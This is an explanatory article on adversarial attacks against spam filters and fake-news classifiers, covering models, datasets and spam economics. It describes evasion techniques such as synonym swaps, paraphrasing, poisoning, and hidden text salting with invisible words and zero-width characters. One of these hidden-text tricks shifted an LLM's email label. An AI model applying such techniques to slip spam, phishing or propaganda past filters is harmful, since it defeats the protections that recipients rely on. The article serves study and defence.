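# Adversarial robustness of spam filters and fake-news classifiers

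## What do these classifiers do, and what counts as an attack on one?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. A spam filter separates spam (unwanted bulk or fraudulent email) from ham (legitimate email). A fake-news classifier labels an article or claim as fake or real, usually from its text alone. Both face writers who want their text mislabeled and can reword it without losing its message. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving the right label despite such rewording. Spam filters were among the earliest test cases. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations against them to 2004, nine years before researchers found an effective way to fool image-recognition networks with tiny changes to a picture.

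### From words to a label

One email in trec07p, a public collection of 75,419 messages, offers a homeowner a cheaper mortgage. An article in a collection of real and fake news describes a man who stopped at a burger drive-through during a police chase.

In most experiments, a program first strips the email of its headers and formatting, leaving only the words, and then turns the words into numbers. The simplest way is to use a bag of words, which is a list with one slot for every word in the vocabulary. Each slot records how often its word occurs, or just whether it occurs, so the list doesn't preserve word order. The alternative is to replace each word with a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers, chosen so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The text then becomes a sequence of vectors in the same order as the words.

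The model uses these numbers to compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be spam or fake. A threshold turns the score into a label. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, labels a message spam if its score exceeds the threshold $t$ and ham otherwise. Studies of news articles mostly choose the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 when there are two labels.

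Email filters often need a higher threshold, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an unwanted one. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues show that if blocking a legitimate message is $\lambda$ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the threshold should be $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For a filter that deletes whatever it blocks, they set $\lambda = 999$, so $t = 0.999$. At that threshold, their best filter blocked no legitimate mail but caught only about 63% of the spam, compared with about 83% at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold also makes a filter easier to evade, because a spammer facing $t = 0.999$ only has to bring a message's score down to 0.998.

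### The models

Naive Bayes works on a bag of words. In training it counts how often each word turns up in spam and in ham, and for a new message it combines those frequencies:

$$P(\text{spam} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{spam}) \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{\sum_{k} P(k) \prod_i P(x_i \mid k)}$$

Here $x_i$ records whether word $i$ is present, and $k$ runs over spam and ham. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This is false of any real language, but the method still works surprisingly well. If "mortgage" occurs in 4% of spam and 0.2% of ham, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. If a spammer replaces it with a synonym that is equally common in both, the odds fall by a factor of roughly 20, though the message means the same thing. Naive Bayes is old but not obsolete. Sada and Würthwein (2026), in *LLMs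 or Naive Bayes?*, found that when trained on labelled examples it sorted news by topic with 89.1% accuracy, level with a 27-billion-parameter language model given no labelled examples (89.0%).

A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small window, three words wide in the studies of trec07p, along the sequence of word vectors. Each of the network's many filters computes one number per window, which is high when the words resemble a pattern learned in training. The network keeps only the highest number from each filter, and a final layer weights and combines these into the score. A telling phrase can therefore have its full effect on the score wherever it appears in the email. Some CNNs take characters as input instead of words.

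A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text one word at a time. At each word, it updates a set of numbers, called its hidden state, using the word's vector and the previous state, so changing an early word can alter everything computed after it.

BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, is a transformer, a kind of network that represents each word with numbers that depend on the other words in the text. The word "bank" therefore gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "transfer", whereas a fixed word vector is the same in both contexts. Developers first hide words in a large body of unlabelled text and train the network to predict them from the words around them. Someone who wants a spam filter then fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on labelled emails. *AURA* (2026), a paper on email threats, cites F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.98 for two BERT variants that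 sort phishing, spam and legitimate email. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of messages that should have been flagged and were.) Fine-tuning also works on larger models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) applies it to two of Meta's Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

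A large language model can also classify emails or articles without training on labelled examples. The user describes the task in a prompt, pastes in the text and takes the reply as the label. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, uses a prompt that gives the model the role of a fact-checking journalist, followed by the question "Is this news article fake or real?" and an instruction to answer in one word. Prompts are called zero-shot if they contain no worked examples and few-shot if they contain several. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) also uses prompts with a codebook of criteria or an instruction to reason step by step. Even GPT-4, now several generations old, reached an F1 of 0.95 on one public email collection without task-specific training, according to *AURA*.

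### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Spammers do this by disguising typical spam words or padding a message with words from ordinary mail, both examples from *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017).

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by its occurrence in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails full of dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, every word in the dictionary gets a higher spam score, so the filter becomes more likely to flag legitimate mail. Poisoning can make a filter useless to its owner without getting any particular advertisement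 delivered.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier under attack, called the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which words most affect the score. In a black-box attack, they can only submit texts and see the output. NIST divides black-box attacks into those where the attacker gets the model's scores and the harder case where they get only the final label. A spammer who opens an account with a mail provider and sends it test messages faces the harder case, because they learn only which folder each message landed in. A prompted language model that gives a one-word answer also provides only a label.

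An attacker with limited access to the target can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and send the resulting texts to the target in the hope that they work there too. White-box results are still useful, as NIST points out, because they test a system against the worst case.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier errs while a person would still give it the original label. The mortgage email is one of several in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), the first version of a paper that Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) later expanded as *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. The attack replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until a word-level CNN changes its mind about the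 label:

| Version | Text (shortened) | Spam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | your loan application is waiting dear homeowner are you still paying too much for your current mortgage? … your approval is waiting | 89% |
| Altered | your borrower apps is hoping pricey landowner are you still paying too much for your current subprime? … your ratification is expecting | 0% |

The result is clumsy, but a recipient could still tell that somebody is selling loans. The oddest swap, "dear" to "pricey", occurs because the method picks replacements from a space of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. Each word has only one position in that space, so "dear" is close to "pricey" even when it opens a letter.

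The edits to the burger article were subtler. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that paraphrases whole sentences as well as single words. It changed "Man" to "Guy" and "drive-thru" to "drive-through", and made a few more changes of this kind. An LSTM that had rated the original article 100% fake rated the edited version 77% real.

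The formal definition comes from work on images. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ a wrong label. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The first condition requires the label to change. The second keeps the total change to the pixels under a bound $\epsilon$, small enough that nobody would notice it. For text, the 2018 paper keeps the first condition and puts a more general measure of difference, $c$, into the second:

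$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad c(x, x') \le \gamma$$

Both $c$ and $\gamma$ can stand for several measures and bounds at once. The paper uses two measures: the distance between the two texts' average word vectors, which approximates their difference in meaning, and the difference between the probabilities a language model assigns to them, which approximates their difference in fluency. For spam, the experimenters dropped the fluency bound because so much of the original spam was malformed that the language model was no help. The attack also has an edit budget, which lets it change at most half of the words.

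Other papers write the second condition differently. Lei and colleagues cap the number of replacements, allowing changes to 20% of the words in their main tests. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) requires a minimum similarity between the two texts instead of a maximum difference. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) adds that the classifier must have labelled the original correctly, as judged by an "oracle", an imagined model that always gives the true label. None of these formulas directly requires the altered text to keep its true label. The bound is supposed to guarantee that, but whether it does depends on how well the chosen measure tracks meaning.

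### Why "small" is hard to define for text

Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph by an amount too slight to see, and the sum of the shifts is a sensible measure of how different the picture looks. Words are discrete. There is nothing halfway between "loan" and "borrower", so anyone who compares the two versions of a text can see every edit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

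Counting edits doesn't solve the problem, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters one word and reverses the comparison. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling a few other words alters many characters, but a human can still work out the line. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" is acceptable modern English, but no reader would believe Shakespeare wrote it. The researchers derive four kinds of constraint from such cases, covering meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

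The appropriate limit on changes to the text depends on the attack. A spammer can misspell words as long as the recipient understands the offer, but a fabricated news story that has to pass as journalism probably can't include a spelling like "5umm3r's". So "small" changes can mean quite different things in two studies, and loosening the limit makes any attack look stronger.

### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. The accuracy gap is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of texts the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies afterward.

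Say a filter labels 990 of 1,000 messages correctly before an attack and 400 after it. Clean accuracy is 99.0%, adversarial accuracy is 40.0%, and the gap is 59.0 points. The attack turned 590 of the 990 correct labels into errors, so its success rate is 590/990, or 59.6%. (This assumes that the attack leaves the 10 messages that were already wrong alone.)

The two figures are nearly equal here only because the filter was nearly perfect before the attack. If a weaker fake-news classifier gets 700 of 1,000 articles right before the attack and 110 after, the gap is again 59 points, but the success rate is 590/700, or 84.3%. Comparing one study's gap with another's success rate can therefore be very misleading, especially for fake news, where clean accuracy varies more.

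All four measures also combine two kinds of error. In the spam example, the 590 new mistakes could be spam that reaches the inbox, which is what a spammer wants, or legitimate mail that ends up in quarantine. Experiments often include both. For example, one of the altered trec07p emails that Lei and colleagues print is a harmless question about programming, and the attack changed its classification from 100% ham to 100% spam. Cormack recommends reporting the errors separately, as a false positive rate (the share of ham that the filter labels as spam) and a false negative rate (the share of spam that it labels as ham).

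## Why are spam filtering and fake-news detection natural targets?

Most text classifiers have nobody trying to fool them. If a program files a football report under business news, the reporter gains nothing from the mistake and probably never hears about it. A classifier becomes worth attacking when the author of a text gains if it passes, controls every word of it, can easily retry after a failure, and can see whether an attempt worked. All of this is true of spammers, but it is less true of people who spread false stories, some of whom never have to get past a classifier.

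### What it pays to get an email through

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its operators, by running eight of the machines that relayed instructions through it. As spam templates passed through these machines, the researchers changed the links to point to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which logged attempts to buy but took no payment details.

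| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Emails that reached an inbox | unknown | unknown |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders averaged close to $100 and would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. They strongly cautioned against applying these rates to other campaigns, and 28 orders is a very small number to extrapolate from.

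The margins still look thin. Spam-sending services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, while Storm's emails earned about $8 per million. Anyone paying that rate would have lost money, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were selling the products themselves. They also thought that such thin margins would make spammers vulnerable to new defences.

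Spammers have a strong incentive to evade filters because their margins are thin. Of the pharmacy emails that Storm sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts, only 0.00683% reached the inbox, or about one in 14,600. If sales are proportional to inbox deliveries, a rewording that got one email in 1,000 into the inbox would have multiplied revenue from Gmail users by about 15, with no change in the cost of sending. But wording was only part of what stopped the mail. Hotmail's servers rejected most of it, and many providers refuse mail from blacklisted machines however it is worded.

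Spammers can retry with very little effort or expense. The Storm botnet's templates filled in subject lines, random identifiers and other details from lists, so every recipient got a different message, which Kanich and colleagues describe as a way of evading filters. Each infected machine also reported which deliveries had succeeded. These reports were a crude signal because Gmail accepted much of the mail and later moved it to the junk folder, but a spammer with a test account can check that folder directly. Some senders now get feedback from real recipients too. *CSS abuse for evasion and tracking*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes emails whose styling code tracks what the recipient does, so the sender would also learn that the message got through.

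Fraud aimed at a single company has very different economics. In business email compromise, a criminal might pose as the chief executive and ask the finance department for a wire transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists $3.05 billion in losses from this kind of fraud, second only to investment fraud. That total came from 24,768 complaints, an average of about $123,000 each. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints but only $215.8 million in losses, or about $1,100 per complaint. These figures don't measure filter evasion, since a fraudulent request can come from a hijacked account whose mail would normally pass a filter. Still, an average loss of $123,000 suggests that a criminal can profit from spending an afternoon on the wording of one email.

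Evading a spam filter may take less than an afternoon. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed an ordinary phishing email as the control in an experiment on human readers. They took examples from their own inboxes, but many email clients blocked them, often because the text or links had appeared in earlier spam reports. So the researchers made the email gradually less suspicious until every client they tested accepted it. They had to carry out this small evasion attack before they could start their experiment, which wasn't about evasion. The resulting email still got 12% of its roughly 25 recipients to click.

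### Who gains from a false story

People publish false stories for money or for political ends, and the motive affects how they would respond to a filter. A site funded by advertising earns money from each page view, so its owner needs readers and doesn't much care what the story claims. If a platform blocks one false story, the owner can write another. A political operation wants people to believe a particular claim and can run at a loss for as long as its backers fund it. It therefore has more reason to keep a blocked claim and reword it, and the attacks in this field simulate that kind of rewording.

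Political operations are also getting cheaper to run. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. According to the same article, the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence campaigns.

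How much a classifier hinders a fake-news writer depends on where the story appears. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, write that major platforms commonly use classifiers for moderation, either to pick out posts for human reviewers or to detect bad content automatically. They name Google and Twitter (now X) as examples of automatic detection. A platform may reject a flagged text or remove it after publication. Their account dates from 2023, and the Google page they cite concerns spam in YouTube comments, so the paper is weak evidence that any platform today removes news articles because of their wording alone.

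The same researchers describe a hypothetical attack in which a foreign actor wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Similar messages had circulated in a misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020, so a platform's filter would probably block it. The attacker changes "approaching" to "coming" and tries again. In one of the researchers' tests, an automated attack went through 26 versions of a sentence from a news article before an LSTM stopped labelling it propaganda. The successful version replaced "Despite" with "Given".

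On a real platform, making 26 attempts could be difficult, because moderators can act against the account as well as the text. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* cites researchers who found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts in a campaign called Operation Overload, while X had taken "minimal action". Retrying is therefore much harder on some platforms than on others. The campaign also emailed examples of its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate, presumably because even a debunking brings an audience. This fits badly with the idea that such campaigns try to evade detection.

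### Do real senders alter text to fool a filter?

Some attackers certainly try to evade filters, and the clearest evidence comes from email. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes hidden text salting, a technique that Talos monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. The sender adds irrelevant text to an email and uses the email's styling code to make that text invisible. One scam message that imitated PayPal contained the sentence "Great news, we've got your order" in type one pixel high. An English phishing email that imitated the retailer Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, which caused Microsoft's language detection to misidentify the email's language. Another email had zero-width characters between the letters of "Norton LifeLock", so a person sees the brand name as usual, but a program that searches for that exact string doesn't find it.

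Recipients can't see the hidden text, so it only makes sense as an attempt to influence software. It might work on a simple filter because a program that strips the formatting from an email can keep the French words while removing the instruction that hid them.

Talos analysts also checked about a month of emails that Cisco customers had reclassified, and found code for hiding content far more often in spam than in legitimate email. The code alone doesn't prove that an email is spam, since legitimate senders use it for tracking images and for layouts that adapt to a phone screen. How well salting works is less clear. The analysts write that inserting random characters into keywords raises a campaign's success rate "significantly", but they give no figure, and Cisco sells email filters. In their own demonstration, salting a phishing email with hidden filler changed how GPT-4o mini, a small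 language model from 2024, labeled it, from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting".

### Machine-written spam and propaganda

Evidence that spammers and propagandists use language models is much easier to find, but most of it isn't about evasion. They might use a model to get past a filter, produce more text, or write more convincingly, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the text.

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda presented the main study of machine-written email at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. They ran a detector of machine-written text on Barracuda's email data from 2022 to 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they assumed people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they treated any flagged email from before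 then as a false positive. By April 2025, the detector attributed 51% of spam to language models. For business email compromise, the figure was 14%, according to the trade site SmarterMSP.

These numbers measure how common the tools had become, not how well they evade filters. Barracuda says a language model probably wrote most of the messages in the average junk folder, but those are messages the filter caught. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar, with little change in strategy, and that this makes spam harder to detect. The SmarterMSP article likewise suggests that more formal and correct writing "likely" helps malicious email get past detection systems. Both claims are plausible, since bad spelling has long been a sign of spam, but they are inferences from how the emails read. Testing them would require sending polished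 and unpolished versions of the same email through the same filter.

Victims seldom know that AI was involved. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in the FBI data (about 0.5%) mention AI, whereas the detector flagged 14% of the emails that Barracuda collected. Reported frauds and collected emails are different things, but a gap that large suggests that complaints are a poor guide to who or what wrote the email.

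There is good evidence that AI can write persuasive phishing emails. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written on its own, the same share as for emails by human experts. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. Their experiment had only 101 participants and used models from 2024, but *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from 7,700 participants. In that study, a language model looked up each person from their email address and wrote them a tailored message. Personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. Personalising the emails cost very little.

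Personalised spam gives a filter less repeated text to recognise, even if the spammer personalised the emails for another reason. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies of phishing and language models in *SoK*, and a handful of the methods they catalogue deliberately rewrite a message to get it past a detector while keeping the scam intact. These are laboratory methods, so they don't show how often criminals do the same.

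In the best-documented propaganda case, the operators used AI to publish more. They ran DCWeekly.org, a website with ties to Russia that used a language model to rewrite news. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output while its articles stayed as persuasive as before. Nothing in this suggests that the operators were trying to fool a classifier. They were publishing on their own site, which had no classifier, so a filter would have mattered only once somebody posted the articles on a platform that used one.

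Some propagandists don't hide their use of AI. *Generative Propaganda*, a different work with the same main title, is based on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. The researchers concluded that deception wasn't the main reason for using AI. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

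### Why researchers chose these tasks

Evidence of evasion in practice is fairly strong for spam and weak for fake news. Researchers have nonetheless used both tasks heavily. The main reason Przybyła and colleagues give is that both have an obvious adversary, an author with "both motivation and opportunity" to experiment on the filter.

Both tasks are also convenient to study. Anyone can download trec07p or a public collection of labelled news, whereas a mail provider's real traffic is private. With two labels, there is only one wrong answer, so it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded. High accuracy on unaltered text also makes results easier to interpret, because if a filter classifies 99% of unaltered emails correctly, nearly every error after an attack is caused by the attack.

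Some tasks don't come with two labels, so researchers sometimes have to create them. Przybyła and colleagues built the BODEGA benchmark from four existing misinformation datasets. In one of them, professional annotators had labelled passages in 371 newspaper articles by propaganda technique, using 14 categories. BODEGA only labels whether each sentence contains any propaganda technique. This makes attacks simple to score but loses most of what the annotators recorded.

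Natural targets can also be hard to attack. Przybyła and colleagues point out that in the 2020 paper that introduced TextFooler, a widely used word-replacement attack, the fake-news classifier was significantly more resistant than classifiers of topic or sentiment, even though it is far less obvious who would attack those. They also complain that almost every earlier study of misinformation detection used a different dataset, classifier and attack, which makes it hard to say how vulnerable these systems are in general.

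### Where the two tasks differ

A spam email has to get the recipient to do something. Chen and colleagues analyze the example "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." The suspended account is a pretext, and the deadline adds pressure. A scammer can replace either, but the email still needs the request and a link or some other means of carrying it out. Even a fraudulent email with no link has to ask for the money. A defender can therefore look for these elements even when the wording changes. Links were part of the problem for Heiding and colleagues, whose first emails contained some that people had already reported.

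An attacker has more room to rewrite a fake article than a spam email because, unlike the email, a false story has no part that must stay the same. The attacker can change which power plant caught fire, raise the number of deaths or drop a name that a fact-checker has looked into, and the story may serve its purpose just as well.

The attacker's freedom to change the text also makes experiments on fake news harder to interpret. An unsolicited loan offer is still spam however it is worded, because the label depends on the email's purpose. But whether an article is fake depends on facts, and changing one number or adding "not" can turn a false claim into a true one. If an attack can change details, someone has to check that the altered article still deserves its original label.

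Many fake-news classifiers can't check claims against outside sources. In BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task, for instance, the classifier is given only the article, so it has to rely on the writing style it has learned to associate with unreliable outlets. An attacker can then change the style and keep the false claim.

The attacker doesn't have to be the author. Przybyła and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which the attack consisted of text added to the original, for example as a comment underneath. If a classifier takes comments as input along with the article, any reader who can post one may be able to change the label.

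## What do the TREC 2007 spam corpus and the fake-news collections contain?

Studies of both tasks repeatedly use a few public collections, most of them from 2018 or earlier. The best documented is trec07p, whose labels human judges settled. The fake-news collections are labelled more crudely, and in several of them an article counts as fake because of the website that published it, even if nothing in it is false. In both fields, a classifier can score well by recognising where a text came from.

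### Three months of mail to one server

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of workshops at which research groups test their systems on the same data. It had a spam track from 2005 to 2007, and trec07p is the public corpus from the final year. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) reports 25,220 ham (legitimate) messages and 50,199 spam messages, which were all the messages one server received from 8 April to 6 July 2007. A filter that labelled every message as spam would be right 66.6% of the time.

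Many accounts on the server had fallen into disuse but still received a lot of spam, according to the track overview in Voorhees and Buckland's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008). The organisers added honeypot accounts, which exist only to attract mail. They published the addresses on the web and used them to sign up for services, some legitimate and some not. Later they cancelled several of the services and clicked "opt-out" links in spam. Because of the sign-ups, some of the ham is probably newsletters and account notices, which may be easier to tell from spam than a short note from a friend. The organisers substituted some names but otherwise left the messages unchanged.

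The TREC 2007 emails were labeled with a method from the 2005 track, which the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* calls iterative adjudication. In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2007) describes human judges working with the help of several spam filters, none of which competed in the track. This is a sensible way to label 75,419 emails, but if all the filters agreed on a wrong label, the judges may have been less likely to notice.

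The public also helped check the labels of the 2005 corpus, which has 92,189 messages. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes a website called SpamOrHam that showed visitors a picture of each email and let them vote "spam", "ham" or "I'm not sure", so that its creator could compare the votes with the official labels. Even a careful label can be debatable, since people disagree about whether some emails, such as newsletters, are spam.

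### How easy the corpus was in 2007

Twelve groups entered filters. Each filter received the messages one at a time, in order of arrival, and gave each one a label and a spam score. The organisers ran four versions of the test, which differed in how many correct labels the filter got to learn from.

The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower spam score than a randomly chosen ham message. A perfect filter scores 0% and a coin toss 50%. These are the results for one filter from the University of Waterloo:

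| Feedback | Correct labels the filter received | Spam–ham pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Every message, straight after classifying it | 0.0055% |
| Delayed | The first 10,000 messages, then none | 0.0086% |
| Partial | 30,388 messages, all for one recipient | 0.0516% |
| Active | Up to 1,000 messages of the filter's choice | 0.1215% |

With immediate feedback, the filter misordered about one pair in 18,000 (0.0056%), the best result of any entry. Another group's filter misordered 0.0144% of pairs after training on 1,000 labels. By these standards, trec07p was close to solved in the year it came out, long before anyone tried a neural network on it.

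Actual labels show more errors because they depend on a threshold as well as on the scores. NIST published the counts for another Waterloo run with partial feedback. It mislabelled 138 of the 25,220 ham messages (0.55%) and 882 of the 50,199 spam messages (1.76%), an accuracy of 98.6%.

The table also contains a small test of how well filters cope with new conditions. With delayed feedback, the Waterloo filter classified most of the three months' mail without learning anything new, and it did only slightly worse. With partial feedback, it had three times as many labels as with delayed feedback, but they all came from one person's mail, and it put six times as many pairs in the wrong order. A filter from South China University of Technology also did worse with partial feedback than with delayed (0.0719% against 0.0342%). For both filters on this server, a change of recipient hurt performance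 more than the passage of a few weeks.

The trec07p corpus covers only three months, though. The organisers also ran the filters on a private corpus of 161,975 messages, all the email one person received from December 2006 to July 2007. On this corpus, the Waterloo filter scored 0.0076% with immediate feedback. When it got labels only for the first 20,000 messages, its score rose about tenfold to 0.0787%, whereas the same restriction on trec07p raised it by just over half.

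### The other email collections

Some robustness studies use older or smaller collections than trec07p. These collections differ mainly in where their ham came from, because people share their spam much more readily than their private email.

| Collection | Ham | Spam | Where the ham came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2,412 | 481 | A moderated mailing list for linguists |
| SpamAssassin | 4,150 | 1,897 | Public forums, newsletters and mail that its senders knew might become public |
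| Enron-Spam | 16,545 | 17,171 | Mailboxes of six employees of the energy company Enron |
| trec06p | 12,910 | 24,912 | Pages crawled from the web |
| trec06c (Chinese) | 21,766 | 42,854 | A mailing list |
| trec07p | 25,220 | 50,199 | One server, including disused and honeypot accounts |

elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, warn that the ham in Ling-Spam and SpamAssassin may not resemble a typical inbox. They consider Enron-Spam and trec07p better choices for anyone who wants to build a personal filter. SpamAssassin hasn't gone away, however. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites it along with trec07p.

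Ling-Spam is the clearest example of the problem. Androutsopoulos and colleagues built it for the threshold experiments described in the first section. Its ham is almost all about linguistics, so a filter can do well by learning to recognise linguistics, which wouldn't help someone whose legitimate mail is about other subjects. Enron-Spam has a milder version of the same fault. Its spam came from other sources, so the names of Enron's projects and staff are a strong sign of ham.

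The TREC organisers knew about this kind of giveaway and tried to remove it. For trec06p, they took ham from the web and collected about 22,000 spam messages separately in May 2006, so a filter could have told the two apart by date or address. They therefore altered each spam message to look as if it had gone to the same recipient and mail server as one of the ham messages, at around the same time. They did not need to do this for trec07p, the first public TREC corpus in which all the ham and spam had reached the same server in the same period.

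The Chinese corpus took its ham from a mailing list and its spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to catch spam. The best filter on this corpus put 0.0031% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.0540% for the best filter on trec06p. Cormack calls the Chinese corpus "much easier" without giving a reason. The separate origins of its ham and spam probably made it easier, though the language and the particular spam campaigns could also have contributed.

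### Where the fake news came from

The early attack studies on fake news mostly used a collection by George McIntire, a journalist turned data scientist. McIntire (2017) explains in *Machine Learning Finds "Fake News" with 88% Accuracy* that the fake half was quick to assemble because the data-science site Kaggle already hosted about 13,000 articles from the 2016 US election season. According to Baselight's *Getting Real About Fake News*, which reproduces the description of the Kaggle set, the text came from 244 websites that the browser extension BS Detector had tagged as "bullshit".

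For the real half of the dataset, McIntire scraped 5,279 articles through AllSides, a site that lists articles from across the political spectrum. They came from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, NPR, the Guardian and other outlets, and dated from 2015 or 2016. An equal number of fake articles brought the total to 10,558.

Later researchers used a set of a different size. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* and Lei and colleagues both report 6,336 articles, and *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) puts the public version at around 6,300, half of it political news. Results on "the McIntire set" therefore may not apply to the collection that McIntire's article describes.

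The other collections that turn up in this field differ a good deal in what they hold:

| Collection | Size | Contents | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntire | About 6,300 articles | US news, half of it political | The website |
| Kaggle competition set | About 20,800 articles | News articles, 885 words long on average | A reliable/unreliable tag supplied with the set |
| ISOT | 12,600 real and 12,600 fake articles | Reuters stories, and articles from unreliable sites | The website |
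| PolitiFact | About 1,050 articles | Political news | Fact-checkers' verdicts |
| GossipCop | About 22,100 articles | Celebrity news | Fact-checkers' ratings for the fake stories; most real ones come from one entertainment site |
| LIAR | About 12,800 short statements | Claims, mostly by politicians | Fact-checkers' verdicts, in six grades |

The paper that introduced TextFooler, the word-replacement attack from the previous section, used the Kaggle competition set. The figures for ISOT are from the survey *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). *SEPSIS* (2023) adds that the fake ISOT articles came from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged. The PolitiFact and GossipCop sets are part of *FakeNewsNet*, a repository that also records how the stories spread on social media. Attacks that edit only an article's text do not involve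 the social media data.

### Is the article false, or just the website unreliable?

In the McIntire and ISOT sets, the compilers chose websites they considered reliable or unreliable and gave every article the label of its site, without checking articles individually. This takes little work, which is why such sets can contain tens of thousands of articles.

Judging articles by their source also produces wrong labels. An unreliable site can publish an accurate football score or copy a true story from a news agency, and a good newspaper sometimes makes mistakes. McIntire found a couple of articles in the fake half from outlets with good reputations, including one from The Intercept, an investigative news site. The classifier classed that article as real, which would have been scored as an error.

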